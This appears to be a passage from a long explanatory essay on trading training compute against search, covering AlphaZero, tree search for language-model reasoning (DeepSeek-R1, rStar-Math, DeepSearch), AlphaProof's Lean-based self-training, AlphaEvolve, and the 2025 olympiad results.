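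Larger models came closer to the teacher. A version with 9 million parameters scored 2025, and one with 136 million scored 2259. AlphaZero's network had 27.6 million parameters, so some of its weakness without search may have come from its size. But the gain from the last doubling was only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether more scaling would close the gap with the teacher.

They also think a model trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. Their teacher, Stockfish, stayed the same throughout, so there was no feedback loop to raise the limit. This is distillation, which imitated a strong search with less computation but did not produce stronger play.

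### Training more or searching more

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards of different sizes and found that search and training are partly interchangeable. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computing power could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much for search, until the search was down to a single position.

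For example, if a program had to search 60 positions to play at a certain level, one with ten times as much training could match it by searching only about four. Because training happens once but search adds computation to every move, a company that will use a model billions of times has a strong reason to train it for longer. Someone who needs one very good answer has a reason to search.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them. He was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Strength rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase, until play was close to perfect.

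At the Hex rate, replacing AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations would take roughly 500 times as much training. That figure is unreliable for Go, because 9 × 9 Hex is simple enough for a program to learn perfect play in three hours on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises evidence that strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are small games too.

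Network size complicates the comparison. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) extrapolate from Connect Four and Pentago to suggest that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have used networks up to 100 times larger and become stronger in the same training time. They caution that Go, chess and shogi may follow different laws. Larger networks would have slowed every simulation, so DeepMind's choice of smaller ones could still have been sensible for a program with a time limit.

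### Could a model learn to improve by watching AlphaZero improve?

A 2025 online debate considered whether a model could skip AlphaZero's self-play loop by training on a record of it. Suppose we train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, saving snapshots as it improves. We then train a transformer on data from the snapshots in order, from random play up to 2500. Could the transformer continue to 3500 with no self-play and no further changes to its parameters?

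The participant who posed the question was confident that the answer was no. Copying any one snapshot would be easy, but copying the process that turns a 2500-rated player into a 3500-rated one would be difficult. The participant thought the same was true of human learning. A model might imitate how someone works something out in a few seconds, but not the months of study that turn a confused beginner into an expert.

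The main opponent at first agreed about chess but not about people, arguing that a good enough imitation of a human should also learn as humans do. When asked why the cases differed, the opponent said that a future imitator could reach 3500 after all, if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero. This changes the question, because the original ruled out self-play.

Another participant argued that a language model could carry out the search in text. A context of 200,000 tokens would fit about 200 Go positions, enough to examine 14 moves and 14 replies to each. The model would use these positions to improve its estimate of the original one, then train on the improved estimate. That might work, but it is a form of AlphaZero's loop of searching and then training on the results, which changes the model's parameters.

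Memory seems to be the central difficulty. The 4.9 million games, at about 200 moves each, contain roughly a billion positions, which would take hundreds of billions of tokens to represent.

A model with fixed parameters would have to keep what it learned from those games in its context. It could write itself short notes, but much of a strong player's skill is recognising patterns, which would be hard to put into notes. AlphaZero stores this skill in millions of parameters.

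A fixed model could still gain something by searching more. In Jones's Hex experiments, larger searches made the same network substantially stronger, but the gains eventually levelled off. The sceptic is therefore probably right about the original version of the question, although nobody in the debate produced an experiment to settle it. This limit would apply only to models that stop learning, and developers can keep training a model that began by imitating people.

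### What made the method work

AlphaZero had the exact rules of the game, so its search could compute the position that followed any move and look many moves ahead without accumulating errors about the state of the board. The rules of Go also determine the true value of every position, even though nobody can calculate most of these values. More computation could therefore substitute for more data, so the data limit did not apply. A program can't discover the result of a drug trial this way, because no one has an exact simulator of the human body.

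Every finished game also had a definite result. Human scoring methods in Go are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with stricter rules that give a definite result for any final position. If the scoring had contained a consistent mistake, training would have rewarded the program for exploiting it. Proof checkers offer similar certainty in mathematics, so DeepMind could build AlphaProof on the same principle.

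Chess and Go positions have few enough legal moves to search. A chess position has about 30 on average, and a Go position never has more than 362, including passing. With 1,600 simulations, AlphaGo Zero could have tried every possible first move at least four times. A language model often chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so 1,600 simulations couldn't try each one even once. The search could be limited to tokens to which the policy gives a high probability, but it would then miss good tokens that the policy underrates, and finding those is the main purpose of search.

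Self-play also provided an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as learning from the strongest player in the world, itself. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which moves were better than others. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99 percent of the time carries about 0.08 bits. AlphaZero's games stayed close to even because its opponent improved whenever it did. A fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as a model improves, so a model that can solve nearly all of them has little left to learn from practising on them.

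## Does tree search improve models that reason in ordinary language?

Tree search often helps a language model answer questions whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics, although methods that use less computation can achieve much of the same gain. There is far less evidence that a model can keep improving by training on what its searches find, as AlphaZero did. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rewards used in search, which guide the answer to one question without changing the model's parameters, from rewards used in training, which change the model for every later question.

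### Choosing the moves

Text has no rules like those of Go, so anyone building a tree search over it has to choose what counts as a move.

A move might be a token, a sentence or a block of 256 tokens. Small moves let the search branch almost anywhere, but they make the tree very deep. Large moves keep the tree shallow, but one move can contain both a good idea and an arithmetic mistake, which the search has to keep or reject together. Many of the systems that Wei and colleagues describe use reasoning steps of several sentences. Others treat a complete solution as a position and a rewrite of it as a move.

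The size of the move doesn't change how many answers are possible. This table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024 tokens:

| What counts as a move | Options per move | Moves | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move in Go | up to 362 | about 200 | up to 10⁵¹² |
| One token | 10⁵ | 1,024 | 10⁵¹²⁰ |
| A 16-token sentence | 10⁸⁰ | 64 | 10⁵¹²⁰ |
| A 256-token block | 10¹²⁸⁰ | 4 | 10⁵¹²⁰ |

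Reasoning models write much longer answers than this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem on a set of recent mathematics competitions.

Nearly all of these possible texts are nonsense, and a good model gives them almost no probability. But even if only two tokens were plausible at each point, a 256-token block would have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, plausible versions. So unlike AlphaZero, which could list every legal move, a search over text has to sample a few candidate steps from the model, and a step that isn't sampled never enters the tree. If each sample has a 2 percent chance of containing the key step, four samples have only about an 8 percent chance of including it.

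Many of the samples will also express the same idea in different words. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives this as one reason tree search has helped language models less than one might expect. The usual selection rule gives each branch an exploration bonus that shrinks with the square root of its visits. If the search has visited one strategy nine times under a single wording, the bonus is a third of what it was after one visit. If it has visited three wordings of that strategy three times each, each wording's bonus is about 1.7 times that size, so the search keeps returning to a strategy it has already explored. The paper proposes learning visit counts that related steps share, and reports better results than strong MCTS baselines on mathematics with tools and on search tasks.

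### Scoring an unfinished answer

The search also requires a way to estimate which unfinished answers are promising. A developer can train a process reward model, which scores each step, or an outcome reward model, which scores only finished answers. Some systems use the language model itself to score its own work. For finished answers, a majority vote among many attempts can replace an outside verifier.

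Wei and colleagues conclude that search works best when the final check is reliable. On mathematics and programming, they report typical gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Search usually adds little to a strong model's ordinary output on open-ended writing that can't be marked right or wrong.

An unreliable evaluator can make a larger search worse than a small one. Suppose that one wrong answer in a thousand gets a perfect score, while right answers score slightly lower. A search that looks at ten wrong answers has a 1 percent chance of finding one with a perfect score. With a thousand wrong answers, the chance is 63 percent. The search would then return that wrong answer even if it had also found a right one.

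*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends MCTS for complex reasoning only when the reward model is at least 90 percent accurate. That threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb, because errors matter more in longer answers. If one misjudged step made the search fail, a search whose evaluator was right about 90 percent of steps would complete a ten-step solution only about 35 percent of the time.

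When more search fails to help, the cause can be the search method rather than the evaluator. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that a standard AlphaZero-style search levelled off and then got worse on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as its token budget grew, while a modified search kept improving. One of the changes was sequential halving, which divides the budget evenly among the candidates, drops the weaker half and repeats. This makes it harder for a candidate with one lucky early score to take up most of the search.

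### What search adds in board games

Board games allow a cleaner test of a language model's search, because the moves are well defined and an engine can rate them. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on chess and three other games written as text. It learned to list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one and write down the resulting position. For chess, the estimates in its training data came from Stockfish.

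The researchers then used the model to guide an MCTS program. More simulations made it stronger at chess:

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The full gain of 286 points would give the model with search an expected score of about 84 percent against the same model without it. The ratings are less certain, because Schultz and colleagues estimated them from games against Stockfish at different strengths, and the published ratings for those strengths come from games too fast for the model with search to play. Search also helped in Connect Four and Hex.

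For chess, the program didn't need a separate copy of the rules. The model updated the board correctly in 99.6 percent of randomly generated positions that were far outside its training data. If errors were independent, the board would still be right 96 percent of the time after ten moves. A learned simulator can therefore be good enough for search, at least where the rules are simple and the model has seen an enormous number of examples.

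Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to search without an outside program. They wrote out search trees as text, using Stockfish to evaluate the positions, and trained the model to produce such a tree before choosing its move. It generated a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time, and it played better when it could write a larger tree. In one position, the model at first preferred a queen move that didn't win, but after writing out three lines it found the only winning move.

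This gives some support to the suggestion, from the online debate about imitating AlphaZero, that a language model could carry out a search in its own text. But the trees were small, at most two moves deep and four moves wide in the tests, and came from an engine stronger than the model. Like Ruoss's chess transformers, the model learned from a fixed teacher rather than from its own discoveries.

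Schultz and colleagues' model also couldn't hold a conversation, because its training data contained only games. They see no fundamental obstacle to combining its abilities with natural language, but they leave open how to design a good value model for general conversation. Stockfish can evaluate almost any chess position, but no comparable tool exists for evaluating an unfinished argument.

### Cheaper uses of the same computation

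A fair test of tree search compares it with other methods that use the same amount of computation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n complete answers and an evaluator picks the best one. Majority voting also samples several answers but takes the most common final answer, so it needs no evaluator. A model can also use all its tokens on one long chain of thought, in which it checks its work and tries other approaches.

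Voting is simple and can be remarkably effective. DeepSeek compared single answers with a vote among 64 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition:

| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, gained nearly 28 points from voting, without a tree or an evaluator. GPT-4o gained only four, probably because its right answers were seldom the most common ones. Voting works here for the same reason that low temperature helped the chess models. The errors are scattered, so a right answer that keeps recurring is more common than any one of them.

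A better selection method could have helped R1 only a little. At least one of its 64 answers was right on 90.0 percent of the problems, so perfect selection among them could have added only 3.3 points to the vote's score, or one problem on the 30-problem test. To do better, tree search would have to solve problems that all 64 independent attempts got wrong.

Long chains of thought also did well against voting in DeepSeek's tests. On the set of competition problems mentioned earlier, GPT-4o got 24.7 percent right, averaging 711 tokens per problem. A vote among 16 of its answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem and barely improved the score. R1 used fewer tokens than the vote and got 61.8 percent right. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the difference to R1's ability to notice a mistake and backtrack, whereas independent answers can't build on one another. The comparison shows that R1 uses extra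 tokens well, but the two models were also trained differently, so one long answer may not beat a vote for every model.

Tree search could in principle keep a good beginning instead of rewriting it in every sample, and abandon a bad line that a single chain might follow to the end. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) cites earlier work in which MCTS was more accurate than best-of-n sampling and beam search, a method that keeps only the few best partial answers at each step. According to the same passage, MCTS also took more computation time, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra computation.

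Counting only the tokens that the model writes can hide much of this cost. Wei and colleagues propose adding up all the computation, where P is a model's number of parameters and T the number of tokens it processes:

total cost ≈ 2 · P(policy) · T(policy) + 2 · P(evaluator) · T(evaluator) + cost of checking

A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations to write 1,000 tokens. If an evaluator of the same size reads every token once, the number of operations doubles. A search that writes as many tokens as a vote among 32 answers should then be compared with a vote among 64. Many reported gains are instead measured against greedy decoding, which is one of the weakest methods and one of those that use the least computation.

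### When a larger budget stops helping

With a small budget, a tree search may not finish any answer. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods with Meta's Llama models on GSM8K and on Math500, a set of 500 problems of varied difficulty. One method, DPTS, is a form of MCTS. Its tree had up to four branches at each point and a depth of 16 steps.

With a nominal budget of 3,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model using DPTS produced no complete answer on 74 percent of the Math500 problems. At 10,000 tokens, it still failed to finish on 31 percent. The search had used its early tokens to explore different beginnings, before there were enough results to judge which were worth continuing.

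For the 3-billion-parameter model, the larger budget seems to have helped mainly by letting the search finish. When the budget increased from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, the share of Math500 problems with at least one complete answer rose from 29.4 to 71.2 percent, and accuracy rose from 23.4 to 45.5 percent. Accuracy on the problems with a complete answer fell from about 80 to 64 percent, presumably because the search was now finishing on harder problems.

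The other method, SSDP, merges steps that seem similar, which seems likely to help a search that keeps exploring rewordings. It usually found a first answer much sooner. But when SSDP merges two steps, it permanently discards one of them and everything that might have followed from it. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it had nothing left to explore on 1,308 of 1,319 problems at the lowest budget, and its accuracy stayed around 24 percent however many tokens the researchers allowed.

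Mahila and colleagues suggest that a search should merge aggressively at first and more cautiously once it has found an answer. They compared the two tree methods with each other but not with voting. That omission is important for easy problems, because several thousand tokens would usually be enough to generate multiple complete solutions to vote on.

Wei and colleagues likewise see little reason to search on easy problems, since the model is likely to be right without it. They would also avoid search when checking takes so much compute that little is left for exploring. In mathematics, the systems they survey typically use 16 to 128 simulations, compared with the 1,600 per move that AlphaGo Zero used in training.

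### Training on what the search finds

DeepSeek tried to reproduce AlphaZero's full loop while developing R1. The researchers prompted a language model to tag the steps of its reasoning so that the search could treat each step as a move. They used MCTS, guided by a value model trained in advance, to find answers to a set of questions. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

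The tree search didn't work well at scale, for two reasons. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how many the search could explore from each point. This sometimes left the model stuck with a solution that was better than nearby alternatives but not good enough. Second, the search relied on a value model at every step, and it was hard to train one that could judge partial answers precisely. Without better value estimates, the next round of search did little to improve the language model.

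DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models. In general reasoning, it is often unclear where one step ends and whether an intermediate step is right. A model in training also learns to exploit an evaluator's mistakes.

*DeepSeek-R1* says that MCTS can still improve answers when a value model is already available, and that the failure doesn't rule out the approach. The experiments took place early in the project and the paper gives no scores for them, so they are evidence that the loop is difficult to build but only weak evidence that it can't work.

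A Microsoft team had more success in the same month. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one small language model to propose steps and another to score them. Each step contained an explanation and Python code, and they ran the code to check part of the reasoning. They used the search results to train better versions of both models, which they then used in the next search. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they did this for four rounds, starting from 747,000 problems and producing millions of solutions.

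The system avoided some of DeepSeek's difficulties by working only on mathematics. Code made it clearer what counted as a step and whether it contained a calculation error, although code can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. The scoring model also didn't have to learn an exact value for every step, because a different training method replaced those noisy targets.

Guan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 58.8 to 90.0 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, which put it 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. On the AIME, the system solved an average of eight problems out of 15. The final scores include search guided by the scoring model, so the 31-point gain on MATH reflects both retraining and the use of search when answering.

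DeepSeek later reached about the same level without search. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the same Qwen model and scored 92.8 percent on MATH-500 with single answers, as well as the 55.5 percent on the AIME shown above. The two models may not have been tested on identical problems. More importantly, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from R1, a far larger and stronger model, while *rStar-Math* used no distillation from a superior model. The DeepSeek scores show that a small model can be this good at mathematics without tree search, but anyone trying to surpass the best existing model has no stronger one to learn from. The Microsoft result is therefore more relevant to the human-data ceiling.

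*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) puts MCTS inside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those that pass a correctness check. It builds a tree of partial answers, whereas ordinary RLVR samples complete answers independently. It calculates the value of each step from checked final answers, so it doesn't need a separately trained value model. In a correct ten-step solution, the last step receives a value of 1, the fifth 0.5 and the first 0.1, because an early step is less responsible for the result.

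DeepSearch also chooses where to continue by comparing unfinished branches across the whole tree, so an early success is less likely to keep it in one part of the tree. If none of the finished answers is right, the model trains on the wrong answer it was most confident about, to make it less likely to repeat that answer.

Running MCTS on every training problem would have taken too much compute, so Wu and colleagues first had the model try each one four times without search. They usually ran MCTS on a problem only if its success rate was below 25 percent, meaning all four attempts had failed. They also stored correct solutions to avoid searching for them again.

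The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95 percent on mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size at the time. Wu and colleagues report that it used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extending ordinary RLVR, whose gains had slowed after thousands of training steps. This is good evidence that search can make training more efficient, but the evidence that it greatly improves final ability is weaker. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* notes that training with tree search can still bring only modest improvements over methods that sample whole answers.

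### The missing climb

No natural-language system has publicly shown sustained improvement like AlphaZero's, though a company may have achieved it privately. Each round of training would have to improve the answers the model gives without search, and searching with the improved model would have to find better answers still. AlphaGo Zero did this over millions of games. DeepSeek attempted it and struggled, while Schultz's chess model learned from Stockfish and never trained on its own searches.

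rStar-Math comes closest, but four rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have continued. Its main test also leaves little room to find out, because a model that scores 90 percent can improve by only ten more points. A chess or Go rating has no such maximum, and researchers can always play a new version against the old one.

The supply of problems is another limitation. DeepSearch concentrates on harder problems as the model improves, but it picks them from a fixed collection, so unlike self-play, it can run out of useful practice. If the search never finds a right answer to a problem, the model learns only which mistakes to avoid.

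Search over text may also become less effective as training succeeds. The model generates the candidates, and training makes it more likely to generate the ones that the search selected before. The samples could then become more alike, leaving the next search with fewer distinct options. Text search has no equivalent of the list of legal moves that AlphaZero can draw on.

DeepSeek eventually abandoned tree search and trained R1 by rewarding complete attempts that reached the right final answer. The model learned to check its own steps and try other approaches within one long chain of thought. This is a kind of search, but it doesn't need a separate value model or a fixed definition of a move.

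## What happens when a computer can check every answer?

If a computer can check answers, a model can practise on problems that nobody has written solutions for. DeepMind built AlphaProof on this idea. The system writes proofs in Lean and improves through a loop much like AlphaZero's. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in detail. AlphaProof became much stronger by training on what its own searches found, but it did not surpass the best human competitors. A year later, models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose scored higher in the same contest.

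### Turning a proof into a game

Even a low error rate is a serious problem in mathematics. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025) argues that a system that wrote 100 papers a day with an error in one of them would be of little use to him, because he would have to check all 100 to find it. He would rather have ten papers a year, each with a computer-verified proof.

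Lean can do this checking. A user builds a proof from short commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows the facts available and the goals that remain. Suppose we want to prove that for every number n there is a larger prime. One tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. We then have to show that p is prime and that p is greater than n. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide 1, which no prime does. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

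AlphaProof treats an unfinished proof like a board position and a tactic like a move. It loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. When a tactic splits the proof into separate goals, the estimate counts only the longest branch. If one goal needs two more tactics and the other needs six, the value is −6, not −8.

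The search chooses tactics with a version of AlphaZero's PUCT formula, after converting the value V into a score between 0 and 1:

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

Here γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a proof one step from completion would score 1, and a proof ten steps away would score 0.39.

Searching in Lean avoids some of the problems of searching over ordinary text. A search over English can waste computation on rewordings of one idea, but when two tactics lead to the same position in Lean, AlphaProof keeps only the more efficient one. Lean also rejects invalid tactics immediately, so they never enter the search tree.

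There are still far too many possible tactics to list, and the search can't explore one that the network never proposes. AlphaProof therefore samples more tactics from the network at positions that the search keeps visiting. When a proof requires several goals to be proved, the search favours the one that looks hardest, since proving the others is useless without it. Because there is no opponent, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move, so it keeps a single tree for the whole attempt and can go back to any earlier position.

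### Eighty million statements

AlphaZero could start every game of Go from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs many different statements to practise on, and people had written very few in Lean. So DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into Lean.

The translator's first examples were about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. It then produced new translations of problems that already had an expert version. If AlphaProof proved the two versions equivalent, the new one became a training example. This brought the collection to about 70,000 examples.

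Before the 2024 olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60 percent of a sample of 50 olympiad problems at the first attempt, but only a third of the sample's problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. DeepMind had it translate each problem in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many were wrong translations, which would spoil a test but did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

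### Learning from proofs and disproofs

AlphaProof's network started as a language model. Before it began to practise, it trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.

For each attempt, a scheduling program picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The scheduler favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, much as AlphaZero benefited from playing an opponent of equal strength. AlphaProof runs a larger search on statements it has recently failed to solve. The network then trains on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, but not on failed attempts. Human steps from Mathlib make up a tenth of the training data.

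AlphaProof settled a growing share of its training statements, and its scores on unseen problems rose too. The network also guided the search much better. The final version solved about 30 percent of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more. The experiments with ordinary language didn't show such sustained improvement, and rStar-Math stopped after four rounds. By the end, however, AlphaProof had settled nearly all of its statements, so further progress might have required new ones.

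Hubert and colleagues report that the main training loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more, so a single chip would have needed nearly 500 years to do both.

### Practising on variants of a hard problem

If every attempt at a problem fails, AlphaProof has no successful steps to learn from. For the hardest problems, DeepMind therefore used test-time reinforcement learning, which keeps training the system after it receives the problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. Its prompts include a few examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. Other software makes smaller changes, and promising variants become the starting point for more.

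This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original. It can solve some of the easier variants, and what it learns from them may eventually help it solve the original.

Hubert and colleagues tested both search and this extra training on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and on 189 from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates:

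| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 percentage points on the IMO problems and 17 on the Putnam compared with the 12-hour search, but it used 1,000 times as much computation. Increasing the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had already added 10.5 and 11.5 points. If each tenfold increase in search had continued to add as many points, another 1,000-fold increase would have added roughly 12 and 13 points without any extra training.

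On that assumption, the variants added only two or three points more than the same amount of search would have. The real advantage is probably larger, because the gains from search usually level off. Measuring it would have required a search of about 500 TPU-days per problem.

In the final results, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had less useful practice there.

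### The 2024 olympiad

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to work on six problems worth seven points each. DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the 2024 problems came out, so the system could not have trained on them in advance.

Experts translated five of the problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so hard to express in Lean that their first day's attempts failed. The sixth problem was in geometry, where Mathlib had too many gaps, so DeepMind gave it to AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised system. It solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

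AlphaProof solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. One of the problems it solved was the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Together the two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions by the official rules and gave full marks to each of AlphaProof's three.

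Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants. Krywko (2025) points out in *DeepMind's latest* that AlphaProof would have run out of time under the students' rules, and that the 21 points it scored on its own would have earned only a bronze medal.

Some problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers for one problem and 98 percent for another, but only 7 percent for the hardest. The correct answer was always among Gemini's proposals, so AlphaProof's success depended partly on a language model's guesses.

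### How far the ability extends

Kontorovich tried AlphaProof on an unfinished step in a project he runs with the mathematician Terence Tao to put major results about prime numbers into Lean. The step concerned the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of primes. It followed easily from a theorem already in Mathlib, but spelling it out for Lean was difficult. AlphaProof produced a long proof that Lean accepted but that even an expert could barely understand.

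The task was less unfamiliar to AlphaProof than Kontorovich suggests. He writes that he was impressed because it had trained only on olympiad problems, which never involve this kind of mathematics, but it had also learned from human proofs in Mathlib, and its practice problems included some from the Putnam. The result still shows that AlphaProof could do useful work outside contests, although on a step that mathematicians could already see was true.

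Outside researchers disagreed about what AlphaProof had achieved. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the computer scientist Teodoro Calonge suggests that systems like AlphaProof adapt solutions from a vast stock of exercises and will probably fail when a new problem doesn't resemble any of them. His view fits the combinatorics failures but doesn't easily explain how AlphaProof solved a new problem that almost no contestant could solve. The mathematician Clara Grima thinks the system has shown ingenuity, because olympiad problems require a lot of it and little background knowledge.

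Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher, stresses that the system needed a lot of expertise and computing power. He sees no sign that it will extend to research that requires new concepts, even in the medium term. Hubert and colleagues accept that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research also involves building new theory.

Language models have now solved open problems, which makes it hard to maintain López de Mántaras's further claim that AI cannot solve entirely new ones. His doubt about new concepts is better supported. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that the systems still mostly reuse techniques from the existing literature.

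### Improving a program instead of a model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses a language model to search for better programs, without training the model. A person supplies a working program and a scoring function that measures how well any version of it performs. The model reads some of the best versions so far, along with their scores, and proposes changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then keeps the promising ones for the model to change further. After many rounds, the best program can be far better than anything the model would have written on its first attempt.

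AlphaEvolve's best-known record is for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method uses 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Saving one multiplication matters because software can divide a large matrix into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with five levels of the new method takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 percent fewer. Mathematicians already knew methods for 4 × 4 matrices with 48 or fewer multiplications, but those rely on a × b equalling b × a. That isn't true of blocks, so the older methods can't be applied repeatedly.

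The record more clearly goes beyond human work than AlphaProof's olympiad score does, because mathematicians had looked for a better method for decades and anyone can verify this one with algebra. But the search that found it did not make the language model more capable. Unless developers train the model on the discovery, it will start the next problem with the same ability as before.

AlphaEvolve also depends on telling slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones. This is easy when the goal is to use fewer multiplications. It is much harder for a proof, which is either complete or not. AlphaProof has to use a trained network to estimate how long the rest of a proof will be.

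Counterexamples are often easier to check than general proofs, since a single object is enough to refute a claim. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers noted that the famous results among ten problems OpenAI solved were counterexamples. He was extremely impressed by them, but we can't judge from such results how well a system can develop a long general argument.

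### Gold medals in ordinary prose

AlphaProof's formal tree search was not needed for a gold medal. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both models read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs in prose within the students' time limits. The paper by Hubert and colleagues, which *Nature* published that November, still described the IMO as beyond the reach of language models, which was no longer true.

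The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's work, so OpenAI's score was not official in the same sense. Other teams also claimed gold that year, and Kontorovich estimates that about half of all the teams claiming it used formal verification. He concludes that it isn't strictly necessary for problems at this level. He also predicted that the 2026 contest would be too easy for the leading companies to bother entering.

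Neither company disclosed enough about its method for others to reproduce the result. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Google DeepMind described a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. The company also trained the model on proofs and gave it good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Kontorovich writes that this model used a specialised system for geometry, which conflicts with the company's statement that the model worked in natural language from start to finish.

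Exploring several lines in parallel is a kind of search, though not the step-by-step tree search that AlphaProof uses. The models may also have learned from automatically checked answers during training. Their success is therefore evidence that an explicit search tree is unnecessary, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model could have reached this level without any search or verifier.

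For research, a formal check may still be essential. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician reports that language models tend to be right about standard topics but subtly wrong about cutting-edge ones. Every model the mathematician asked made the same mistake about one kind of infinite-dimensional structure. A majority vote among these models would have accepted the mistake, but Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on it.

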